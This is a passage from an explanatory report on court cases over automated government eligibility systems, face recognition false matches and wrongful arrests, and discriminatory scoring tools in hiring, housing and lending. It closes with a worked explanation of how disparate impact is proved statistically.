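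In May 2018 the trial judge barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using RUGs to allocate anyone's hours until it had properly adopted the rule, according to the department's website. The department responded with an emergency rule that let it continue, and the judge held it in contempt. The state supreme court overturned the contempt ruling 5–2 in April 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. By then, according to the later federal case *Elder v. Putnam*, the state had replaced RUGs with another tool that also runs the answers to a nurse's questions through an algorithm. The lawsuits restored some people's hours and helped end the use of RUGs, but these rulings did not decide whether its tiers measured need accurately.

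### Idaho's disability budgets

The federal court in Idaho went further and examined whether the state's spreadsheet was reliable enough to set people's budgets. The spreadsheet multiplied details from each person's assessment by numerical weights and added a constant. In July 2011 the state changed the weights, the constant and the details it counted. Many budgets fell, and the notices gave only the new amount, according to a summary of a later appeal by Midpage (2015).

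Such a notice would not help a recipient find the mistake. If the state lowered the constant by $5,000, every budget would fall by that amount even if nobody's needs had changed. A recipient who saw only the new total could not tell whether the assessor had recorded an answer wrongly or the state had changed the formula.

The complaint in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, published by the ACLU of Idaho, alleged cuts of up to 42%. Courthouse News reported a larger one, from $54,965 to $24,476. The class had about 4,000 members, by the ACLU's count, though not all of them lost money. After the court made the state disclose the formula, the plaintiffs' experts could examine how officials had built it. Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer in the case, later said the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records because they contained errors or made no sense. A formula built on the remaining third could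 be badly wrong if the people in those records differed from everyone else in the program.

In its March 2016 due process ruling at summary judgment, the court held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*). An earlier order had restored people's services to their level before July 2011 while the case continued.

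The two sides settled later in 2016. Participants gained the right to copy their assessment records, including the assessor's scoring book, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The state also had to explain budget changes better and write a health and safety standard setting out what someone must show to get a higher budget. These changes matter even if the formula is sound, because an assessor can still enter a wrong answer.

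### Medicaid terminations in Tennessee

In March 2019, Tennessee began using new software statewide to determine who was eligible for Medicaid. The consulting firm Deloitte built most of it. The software had to gather data on each person's income, household and health, then apply the rules for many categories of coverage. For instance, someone who no longer qualifies as the parent of a young child might still qualify because of a disability.

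Thirty-five adults and children sued in March 2020, in the case now called *A.M.C. v. Smith*. After a trial without a jury, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled for them in August 2024. He found that the system often failed to load the right data, assigned people to the wrong households and made incorrect decisions about eligibility. A household error can end someone's coverage even when every wage record is correct. For example, if the software attaches a child to a relative's household, the relative's wages may push the child over the income limit.

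The judge held that the state had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Of the five cases, this is the only one in which a full trial produced such detailed findings about the software. The number of people wrongly cut off is much less clear, because the class includes nearly everyone who has lost coverage since March 2019, and some of them no longer qualified. The plaintiffs sought restored coverage and better procedures, since a federal court generally cannot order a state to pay damages for past harm.

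Similar disputes continue in other states. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes a Michigan resident who lost coverage through Bridges, another eligibility system Deloitte has worked on. The resident's lawyer could not get a meeting with state officials to find out what had gone wrong.

### Why the errors spread and lasted

The agencies could have caught several of these errors with small tests. Before launching Robodebt, officials could have compared the debts produced by averaging with the true debts in a few hundred old claims that had complete payslips. Michigan could have asked employers for weekly wages in a sample of cases, as it did years later during its review. Arkansas could have entered the same patients' data into both its vendor's software and the original version of RUGs. Idaho planned regular tests of its budget tool only after a court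 ordered it to.

A useful test must follow some cases all the way to the final decision and compare that decision with the right answer, because accurate source data can still lead to wrong decisions. Even when the wage and tax records behind the accusations in Michigan and Australia were correct, comparing quarterly or annual totals with weekly or fortnightly reports produced errors. In Tennessee, the software could combine correct records about the wrong people.

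The notices gave no reasons, which made it harder for the people affected to find the error. Legal Aid of Arkansas suggested that recipients open their appeals by saying, "I do not know what I must prove". Someone who receives only a new number can describe their needs but cannot identify a miscoded diagnosis or a wrong weight. Courts faced the same lack of explanation in challenges to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and to the software that scored Houston's teachers.

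In Michigan and Australia, the agencies also moved the burden of proof onto the people they accused. A creditor normally has to show that a debt exists, but a Robodebt became payable if the person could not disprove it. Evidence against an accusation could be hard to get. Michigan's agency struggled to get weekly wage records from employers during its own review, and a former employee with no official powers would probably have had even less success. In Arkansas, recipients who appealed within ten days could keep their old hours of care until the hearing, but they owed the state for the extra care if they lost.

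These weaknesses made each other worse. A bad formula produces more false accusations, fewer people can answer them when the notice is vague, and the agency can mistake their silence for agreement. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that a system works.

### The agencies' case for automation

Agencies had good reasons to want automated systems. Staff cannot closely check every claim during a recession, and two nurses may assign different hours of care to people with the same needs. Matching records can also reveal overpayments that no individual official would notice.

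Michigan's system probably found some real fraud. By May 2017, reviewers had upheld 52.5% of the rechecked cases that involved staff, but only about 7% of the fully automated ones. Staff involvement may have reduced errors, but staff may also have received different kinds of cases, and they still approved thousands of accusations based on averaged wages. Bridge Michigan, which described MiDAS as designed to operate without human oversight, reported that the state later hired Deloitte to replace it under a $78 million contract.

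The Australian government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the income-matching scheme. Instead, it has refunded or canceled the unlawful debts and committed up to about A$660 million in the two settlements. Checking actual fortnightly income would have cost more per case and produced far fewer debts, but the government could have kept the money it lawfully recovered.

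Arkansas had the strongest case for its system. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid told the state in 2018 that it could not simply return to nurse discretion, and that it "would not approve a subjective methodology", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The increases for 43% of recipients could also mean that nurses had assigned many people too little care. But the department never produced data on how large those increases were or who received them, so it could not show that RUGs was fairer. It could also have been consistent without hiding the change from recipients or stopping nurses from correcting obvious mistakes.

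## How do matching systems accuse the wrong person?

Tennessee's eligibility software sometimes attached correct records to the wrong people. Credit bureaus, shops and police departments run a similar risk when they use software to judge whether two names or two faces belong to the same person. After a false match, a lender may reject someone or the police may arrest them because of what a stranger did.

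### TransUnion's terrorist alerts

A name is a poor identifier because many people can have the same one. Suppose 3,000 Americans have the same first and last name as a man on a government blacklist. Software that compares only names flags all 3,000, and at least 2,999 of those alerts are wrong. Comparing dates of birth as well would remove nearly all the false alerts. If the 3,000 were born evenly over 60 years, the chance that even one innocent person shares the listed man's exact birth date is about 13%.

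The credit bureau TransUnion sold lenders an alert that compared only people's names with a list from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control. The list names terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom US companies may not do business. If a Joe Smith was on the list, TransUnion flagged the credit report of every Joe Smith, according to *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision* on Eric Goldman's blog.

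Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert in 2011, when a car dealership in Dublin, California, refused to sell to him because he was "on a terrorist list". His name was similar but not identical to a listed person's (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled*, 2021). He also canceled a vacation because the alert worried him (Class Defense Blog, *Supreme Court adopts robust view of Article III standing limitations in TransUnion*, 2021).

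Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. He argued that TransUnion had not taken reasonable care to ensure accuracy, and that its letters to people about the alerts broke the law's formatting rules. A jury awarded the class about $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four and divided the class. The majority held that 1,853 members had standing to sue because TransUnion had sent their reports to potential creditors. Both sides agreed that no creditor received the other 6,332 members' information during the period the case covered. The majority held that the risk of a future disclosure was not a concrete injury, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. Only Ramirez had standing on the claim about the letters.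 Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that courts had historically let people sue over the violation of a private right.

The court separated the people it considered injured from the rest, but TransUnion had used the same crude method on all 8,185 of them. All of them are therefore relevant to judging the software, even though fewer than a quarter could recover damages for inaccurate reports.

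### Why a face search so often finds someone

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. A passport gate compares one traveler with one photograph and accepts the match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

Police usually have a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, and compare it with everyone in a database. They can set a minimum similarity score, called the threshold, or ask for the most similar faces. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a report by the US standards institute NIST, treats the threshold and the number of candidates examined as separate settings. With the threshold at zero, the software returns a full list of candidates every time, even when the culprit isn't in the database and everyone on the list is therefore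 innocent of the crime.

A strict threshold helps, but its protection weakens as the database grows. Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a million per comparison. This is a realistic setting for checking one face against another: ROC (2025), a face recognition vendor, quotes NIST results at that rate for comparisons of visa and border photographs. If the culprit is absent from a database of *N* photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

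1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*N*

For a million photographs, the chance of no false match at all is about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one.

| Photographs searched | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. But a database may hold several photographs of one lookalike, so false matches cluster. The chance of at least one false match is then somewhat lower than the formula gives, though the average number stays the same.

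Many matches are wrong even if the culprit is often in the database. If police ran 1,000 searches of a million photographs, the culprit might be in the database for 500 of them. Software that found 95% of those culprits and returned about one false match per search would produce 475 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones. A detective who picked one of these matches at random would have the right person about a third of the time.

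In NIST's tests, leading algorithms miss the right person in well under 1% of searches when both images are good mug shots. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, says its errors on visa and border photographs have fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, and that NIST's largest mug shot test searches 12 million identities. But to keep the chance of any false match in a search of 12 million photographs down to 1%, the false match rate per comparison must be about one in 1.2 billion.

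Photographs from a crime scene are often much worse than mug shots. In a Detroit carjacking case, police searched with a screenshot from security video of a woman whose hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline, according to Judge Judith Levy's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025). Levy also cited studies, supplied by the ACLU, that found high false match rates for people of color, women and young people. If one group's false match rate were ten times the one-in-a-million rate, a search of a million photographs of that group would almost always match at least one innocent person. Test results on good photographs are therefore a poor guide to how often police searches go wrong.

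### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

A store that scans every customer runs a new search each time someone walks in. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had built a database of tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or causing other trouble, and that many of the images were poor ones from security cameras and employees' phones. When the software matched a customer to someone in the database, it alerted staff, who might follow or search the customer or call the police.

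According to the FTC's complaint against Rite Aid, one person's image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the matching system's accuracy before using it or tracked its mistakes afterward.

Even an accurate system could produce many false alerts. If it compares each customer with 20,000 images and has a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, each innocent customer has about a 2% chance of setting off an alert. A store with 500 customers a day would get about ten false alerts, probably far more than the number of known shoplifters who came in.

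Rite Aid disputed the allegations and settled without admitting them. It accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, before the ban expired.

### People arrested after a false match

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a 2018 shoplifting and held him for about thirty hours. He alleged that they had identified him from a blurry image (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). His lawsuit also alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on face recognition (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as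 a shoplifting suspect*). The city did not admit liability. It also paid $110,000 to another man, Michael Oliver, whose case ended that August (Kamani, 2026, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*).

Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail over a 2019 theft at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, though he had been 30 miles away at the time. He sued the police and Idemia, a maker of face recognition software, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU wants trial to prove police agency was wrong in biometrics-based arrest*. The defendants asked for summary judgment. Humanoid Liability, a website that lists such cases, reports that Parks settled for $300,000, but this listing is much weaker evidence than a court record.

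Randal Reid, a Georgia man, spent nearly a week in jail after a false match in a Louisiana investigation. The Jefferson Parish sheriff's office agreed to pay him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, was detained longer than anyone else in these cases. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used face recognition to link her to a bank fraud there. Lipps said that she had never been to North Dakota and that her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time. She was released in December after about six months in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

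Lipps sued the city and a detective on September 15, 2026, alleging civil rights violations and malicious prosecution (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). She is asking for $10 million (ABC News, 2026, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*). No court has tested her claims, and the city has declined to comment on them. But Fargo's police chief admitted at a press conference in March that officers had made errors in the investigation, which lends some support to part of her account.

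### How a lead became grounds for arrest

Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead that they must confirm with other evidence. The New Jersey State Police put a warning on their request form: "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST." Probable cause means reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, and police need it to get a warrant. The ACLU of Maryland argues that such warnings don't work, because in most known cases the officers had received one and arrested the wrong person anyway.

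The Parks case shows how quickly a lead can become an accusation. According to Reisman, a lawyer at the ACLU of New Jersey, which supported Parks in court, Parks's lawsuit revealed that a Woodbridge officer photographed a fake driver's license left by the thief and emailed the picture to an investigator in New York. The investigator cropped it, altered it "to get the pixels clear" and ran a search that returned one possible match. A Woodbridge detective replied "that's him" within half an hour.

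The police also had fingerprints, a water bottle with the thief's DNA on it and a shoe he had lost while running away. According to Reisman, they ignored this evidence and Parks's alibi. The detective told the judge that the search had produced a "high profile comparison", a term with no set meaning, and that the two photographs showed the same person. CNN (2021) reported that two witnesses had said the license photograph looked like the thief. The software and the detective, not the witnesses, linked that photograph to Parks.

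In the Detroit carjacking case, the police did ask a witness about the suspect the software had found. In January 2023 a man reported that he had given a woman a lift and that someone she knew had then stolen his car at gunpoint. The search with the screenshot produced 73 candidates. An investigator chose one of them, Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice. The court record does not show how the investigator picked her. The next day another detective put a mug shot of Woodruff from eight years earlier in a photo lineup, and the victim chose it.

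A lineup after a face search is weak confirmation because it largely repeats the same test. The software picks out people who look like the culprit, and the witness then chooses whoever looks most like the culprit. An innocent lookalike can easily pass both, especially if the other people in the lineup look less like the culprit. If the police had found Woodruff through a phone record, the victim's choice would have added much more, since phone records don't depend on looks. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* traces every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit to a lineup based on a match.

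A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant, and officers arrested Woodruff on February 16. She was eight months pregnant and had a large tattoo on her right arm. The detective in charge realized immediately that Woodruff was not the woman in the video, but said she could not disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff left the detention center that evening and went to a hospital for treatment of contractions. The charges lasted until March 7.

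The police had earlier chances to catch the mistake. Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo, and the detective had seen none on the woman in the video. A man officers found driving the stolen car had told them the woman was a Facebook friend called Trinidad. Woodruff argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her home would have cleared her.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan nevertheless ruled for the detective in August 2025. The court held that Woodruff had to challenge what the warrant request said, or show that the detective had deliberately or recklessly lied or left out important facts. Leaving out the tattoo might have been negligent, but negligence was not enough. The detective had not known about the pregnancy, so she could not have concealed it. Under this test, an officer who never checks an alibi may be safer from a lawsuit than one who checks it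 and hides the result.

Levy did not decide whether a match and a lineup together justify an arrest, because Woodruff declined to adopt the ACLU's argument that they did not in this case. Levy added that the detective would probably have been immune anyway, because no earlier case had clearly prohibited the detective's actions. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, according to the Insurance Journal (2025).

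### The police case and Detroit's new rules

After Woodruff sued, Detroit's police leaders defended the software and blamed the photo lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. They had a point, since the software only suggested her and people decided to arrest her. Witnesses also pick the wrong person when no software is involved. A face search can be useful when the police have a picture but no name, as they did at first in that case.

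The benefits of the searches are harder to establish. Reisman, who wants a complete ban, says there is little data showing that they help. The lawsuits cannot supply that data because they leave out the searches that led to the right person. They also leave out innocent people who plead guilty, which Parks considered doing.

Williams's settlement put detailed rules on Detroit's police. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes these among them:

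- Officers may run face searches only for certain violent crimes and serious home invasions. This would have ruled out the search for Williams, whom they suspected of shoplifting.
- Before holding a photo lineup, they need reliable evidence against the suspect besides the match. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time.
- A match and a lineup identification together are not enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Officers need further independent evidence.
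- Examiners must report the quality of the probe image, any changes they made to it and the dates of the suspect's photographs in the database. Prosecutors must receive these reports if they file charges.

The evidence rules are probably the most useful. After Williams's arrest, Detroit began requiring three sign-offs for matches, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), but three people still approved the match to Woodruff. Another new rule bars police from using photographs derived from face searches in lineups, but it might not have helped her because they used a different photograph from the one the search returned. The rule requiring other evidence before a lineup could have stopped the case at that point.

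Detroit also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The police chief called the new policy a "national best practice", according to the Detroit Metro Times. The city cannot weaken its protections for four years, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

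## How do scoring tools disadvantage protected groups, and how is that proved?

A scoring tool can use the right person's records and still unfairly disadvantage them. Some tools allegedly apply an explicit rule about age or another protected trait. Others allegedly ignore facts that would help a protected group, rely on proxies for race, or show housing ads to some groups more than others. Comparing two applications can expose an explicit rule, but proving the other problems usually requires statistics on many people. In most of the best-known cases, the defendants settled before a court tested any such statistics.

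### An age limit in hiring software

iTutorGroup, whose software allegedly rejected women over 54 and men over 59, hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to HR Dive, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's complaint described an applicant who gave her real birth date and got an immediate rejection. About a day later she sent in the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

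The two applications are good evidence because only the birth date changed. If the company had rejected her for her qualifications, the second application should have failed too. One pair could still be a coincidence, but a few more pairs would settle the question. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes giving people a right to run such tests before they sue. If the alleged rule existed, it was disparate treatment, because whoever wrote it chose age as the reason for rejection. The agency would not have needed to compare selection rates.

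The case settled in August 2023, before the planned discovery about the rejected applicants. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the two sides planned to address first whether the tutors were employees, whom the federal age law protects, or independent contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) records that the company denied every allegation, and it contains no findings of fact. Stewart therefore overstates the outcome in writing that the agency "was able to show" that the software filtered out older applicants.

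iTutorGroup paid $365,000 for applicants it had allegedly rejected because of their age in March and April 2020. The agency said there were more than 200 of them, so equal shares would be less than $1,825 each. By then the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it resumes, it must invite the rejected applicants to reapply, and it cannot ask for anyone's birth date before making a job offer. The decree lasts until at least September 2028. A rule like the alleged one would not work without birth dates, but a trained model could still estimate age from a graduation year.

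### A tenant score that left out housing vouchers

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women with housing vouchers, sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent Solutions in Massachusetts in May 2022. A voucher is a public subsidy that the local housing agency pays directly to the landlord. According to the allegations set out in the judge's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023), SafeRent combined credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and evictions into a score between 200 and 800, and took no account of vouchers. The women also alleged that landlords chose the minimum score they would accept without knowing how SafeRent calculated the scores.

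Louis's voucher covered about 69% of her rent. Her old debts might help predict whether she would pay the rest, but they have no bearing on whether the agency would pay its share. When she offered references from landlords and employers, the property manager replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. A different landlord also rejected Douglas, but a housing group helped her appeal and she got the apartment.

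The plaintiffs alleged that leaving out vouchers hurt everyone who had one, and that using credit history hurt Black and Hispanic applicants in particular. They cited October 2021 median credit scores of 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. About 18% of white consumers had subprime scores, compared with 45% of Black consumers.

SafeRent objected that these figures described consumers in general and included no data on who had been refused housing. It also pointed out that credit history was only one part of its score. Kelley nevertheless let the housing discrimination claims proceed in July 2023. She reasoned that if poor credit makes a rejection more likely and some groups have worse credit on average, the policy will predictably reject more people in those groups. The plaintiffs could not say how much weight credit carried because SafeRent kept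 the weights secret, and she did not hold that against them.

The inference is sensible but doesn't show the size of the effect, which could be small if credit history moved most scores by only a few points. Claims that are allowed to proceed can also still fail once a judge hears evidence. In an earlier Connecticut lawsuit over a different screening product from the same company, then called CoreLogic, the court let housing discrimination claims proceed in 2019. After a trial in 2023, it ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved that CoreLogic made housing unavailable.

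Judges have also disagreed about whether a policy on vouchers can support a claim of race discrimination. In *The Inclusive Communities Project Inc v. Lincoln Property Company et al* (2017), which did not involve an algorithm, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed disparate impact claims over a landlord's refusal to take vouchers. Louis and Douglas could also rely on Massachusetts law, which separately bars discrimination based on a tenant's source of income.

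SafeRent settled without admitting anything. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), it agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million was for the rejected applicants and the costs of running the settlement. The court awarded the other $1.1 million to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence that the allegations were true. SafeRent maintains that its scores are legal, as ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports.

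The settlement bars SafeRent, for at least five years, from giving landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders unless civil rights experts have validated the model. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). These terms address the score's omission of vouchers, but they do much less about the racial gap in credit histories, since SafeRent can still score Black and Hispanic applicants who have no voucher.

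### Proxies in student loans and insurance claims

The student lender Earnest allegedly judged borrowers partly by where they had studied. Its underwriting model included the "Cohort Default Rate", which *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes as an average rate of loan defaults associated with particular colleges. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this variable led to unequal outcomes for the state's borrowers.

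A model can disadvantage a racial group even if race is not one of its inputs. Suppose a lender receives applications from 1,000 graduates of each of two colleges, and the default rate is 12% for the first college and 3% for the second. The lender lowers the score of everyone from the first college, including people who have never missed a payment. If 600 of the applicants from the first college and 100 of those from the second are Black, the lender lowers the scores of 600 of the 700 Black applicants (86%) and 400 of the 1,300 other applicants (31%).

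The office also objected to a "knockout rule" that automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status. The rule named the status it excluded, so it was much closer to an explicit age limit than to a proxy. The allegations covered decisions by Earnest's staff as well as its models, and the office said the company's rejection notices were inaccurate and vague. A borrower who received such a notice would have had little chance of discovering that their college had counted against them.

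Massachusetts settled with Earnest after an investigation, although ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) says that the attorney general sued. Earnest signed an assurance of discontinuance, a promise to change its practices that the state files in court. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million, drop the default-rate variable and the knockout rule, and adopt written policies on its use of AI. It admitted none of the allegations, according to Ballard Spahr's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). Because it settled, the state did not have to prove how large the racial gap was or how much of it came from the default-rate variable.

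In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in federal court in Illinois in December 2022, Black homeowners made a similar claim about insurance. They alleged that State Farm's fraud-detection software used data that stood in for race and subjected their claims to extra checks and delays. They did not have the company's records, so they relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. Black customers were 39% more likely than white customers to report having to submit extra paperwork.

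The survey is evidence that customers had different experiences, but it cannot show that software was the reason. The Black customers may have filed different kinds of claims, or individual employees may have asked for the paperwork. State Farm's records could separate these explanations by showing which claims the software flagged and what happened next. In September 2023, Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer allowed one claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed to discovery and dismissed the others. She made no finding about bias, and her ruling brought the homeowners no money and no change to the software.

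### Housing ads that reach some groups more than others

Software can also disadvantage people before they apply for anything. In *United States v. Meta*, the Justice Department alleged that Facebook let advertisers choose audiences by protected traits and offered a tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also alleged that Facebook's own algorithms used protected traits to select who would see a housing ad.

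The last allegation concerns skewed delivery, which can occur even if the advertiser excludes nobody. A landlord might ask Facebook to show an ad to every adult in a city. The budget covers only some of them, so the software picks the users it predicts are most likely to respond. If it predicts slightly more interest among white users, they may see most of the ads. *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which every job ad had the same target audience on Facebook. The ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, while those for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

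Someone who never sees an ad gets no rejection letter and has no reason to suspect anything, so skewed ad delivery is very hard for private plaintiffs to discover.

The government filed the case and announced the settlement on the same day in June 2022, so no court tested the allegations. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act but trivial for a company of its size. Much more importantly, it had to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing ad with everyone eligible to see it, and then adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but 35% of the viewers so far, the system should show the ad to more women.

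The two sides later agreed on numerical targets for the end of 2023 that the outside reviewer could check. For 91.7% of housing ads, the difference by sex between viewers and the eligible audience had to be 10% or less. For estimated race, the same limit applied to 81% of housing ads.

### The steps of a disparate impact claim

The Supreme Court first accepted a disparate impact claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for better-paid jobs, which kept out many Black workers. It had never shown that either requirement measured ability to do the work. The court ruled for the workers without finding that the company had meant to discriminate.

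A modern claim has up to five steps. Kelley applied the first three to SafeRent, though at that stage the plaintiffs only had to plausibly allege them.

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific policy, such as rejecting tenants below a certain score.
2. The plaintiff shows that the policy harms a protected group more than others, usually with statistics.
3. The plaintiff shows that the policy caused the difference. In a 2015 housing case from Texas, the Supreme Court held that a racial imbalance alone is not enough.
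4. The defendant justifies the policy. An employer must show that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and a landlord must show that it serves a legitimate interest.
5. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the defendant's needs.

Federal age claims are easier to defend against. Employers need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and they do not have to adopt a better alternative.

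An expert can test alternatives to a scoring tool by changing the model and rerunning it. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and 4% of its loans go bad. An expert removes the college variable and reruns the model on the same applications. The model now approves 49% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, and the expected default rate rises to 4.1%. The plaintiff would say that the new model is nearly as accurate and much fairer. The lender would answer that the higher default rate puts another $1 million at risk on $1 billion of loans, and the judge would have to decide whether the new model meets the lender's needs.

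Removing one proxy sometimes changes little, because a trained model can recover the same information from an address or job history. To measure the effect, the expert needs to know the applicants' race. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally prevent lenders from asking about race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

### When a gap in selection rates is convincing

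Suppose an employer's tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.6. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is generally a sign of adverse impact. The guideline is a rule of thumb for deciding which practices deserve a closer look, and an employer whose ratio is below 0.8 has not necessarily broken the law.

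The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. To see whether the gap could easily be due to chance, statisticians compare it with its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the tool treated both groups alike. With *n* people in each group and an overall selection rate of *p*, the standard error is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here the overall rate is 40%. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is about nine standard errors, which chance alone would almost never produce. With only 20 people in each group, the standard error is about 15.5 points and the gap is 1.3 standard errors. A fair tool would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time.

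| People in each group | Selected | Ratio of rates | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 and 500 | 0.60 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 6 and 10 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 4,800 and 5,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

Courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard errors as statistically significant. The gap in the last row of the table easily passes the four-fifths test, but it is probably not due to chance. Because it is only two percentage points, a judge might still consider it too small to matter. Using both measures helps avoid treating a tiny or chance difference as discrimination.

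Plaintiffs can prove a disparity more easily if they can study a vendor's whole customer base. At selection rates of 30% and 50%, each group needs about 48 people for the difference to reach two standard errors, and a single apartment building may never have that many applicants. Louis's property manager complained that her statistics did not cover the people who had applied to its buildings. SafeRent's records would have been far more informative than one building's, provided the landlords used similar cutoffs.

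### Real differences in risk or qualification

Defendants often reply that a gap reflects real differences between applicants, which the tool merely records. This can be true even when the gap is very large. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants seek nursing jobs, and a hospital selects 60% of those with a certain license and 10% of those without it.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
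|---|---|---|
| With the license | 400, of whom 240 selected | 800, of whom 480 selected |
| Without the license | 600, of whom 60 selected | 200, of whom 20 selected |
| Overall selection rate | 30% | 50% |

The gap is again nine standard errors, but the hospital selects Black and white applicants with the same license status at identical rates, so differences in license status explain the whole gap. If nurses need the license to do the job safely, the hospital has a strong defense.

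Plaintiffs reply that the explanation holds only if the requirement itself is justified. If the hospital demanded the same license from its payroll clerks, comparing only people with the same license status would hide the effect of a pointless rule. Credit history raises this problem for tenants. An expert who compares applicants with equal credit scores may find no racial gap, but the plaintiffs are challenging the landlord's reliance on those scores.

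SafeRent and its customers did not create the wealth inequalities that affect people's credit. Kelley considered this irrelevant because they chose to rely on those inequalities when they used the score. But the Supreme Court has said that defendants should not be liable for disparities they did not create. The two positions are compatible if a defendant is responsible for the harm its own policy adds, but can still defend the policy by showing it predicts something important.

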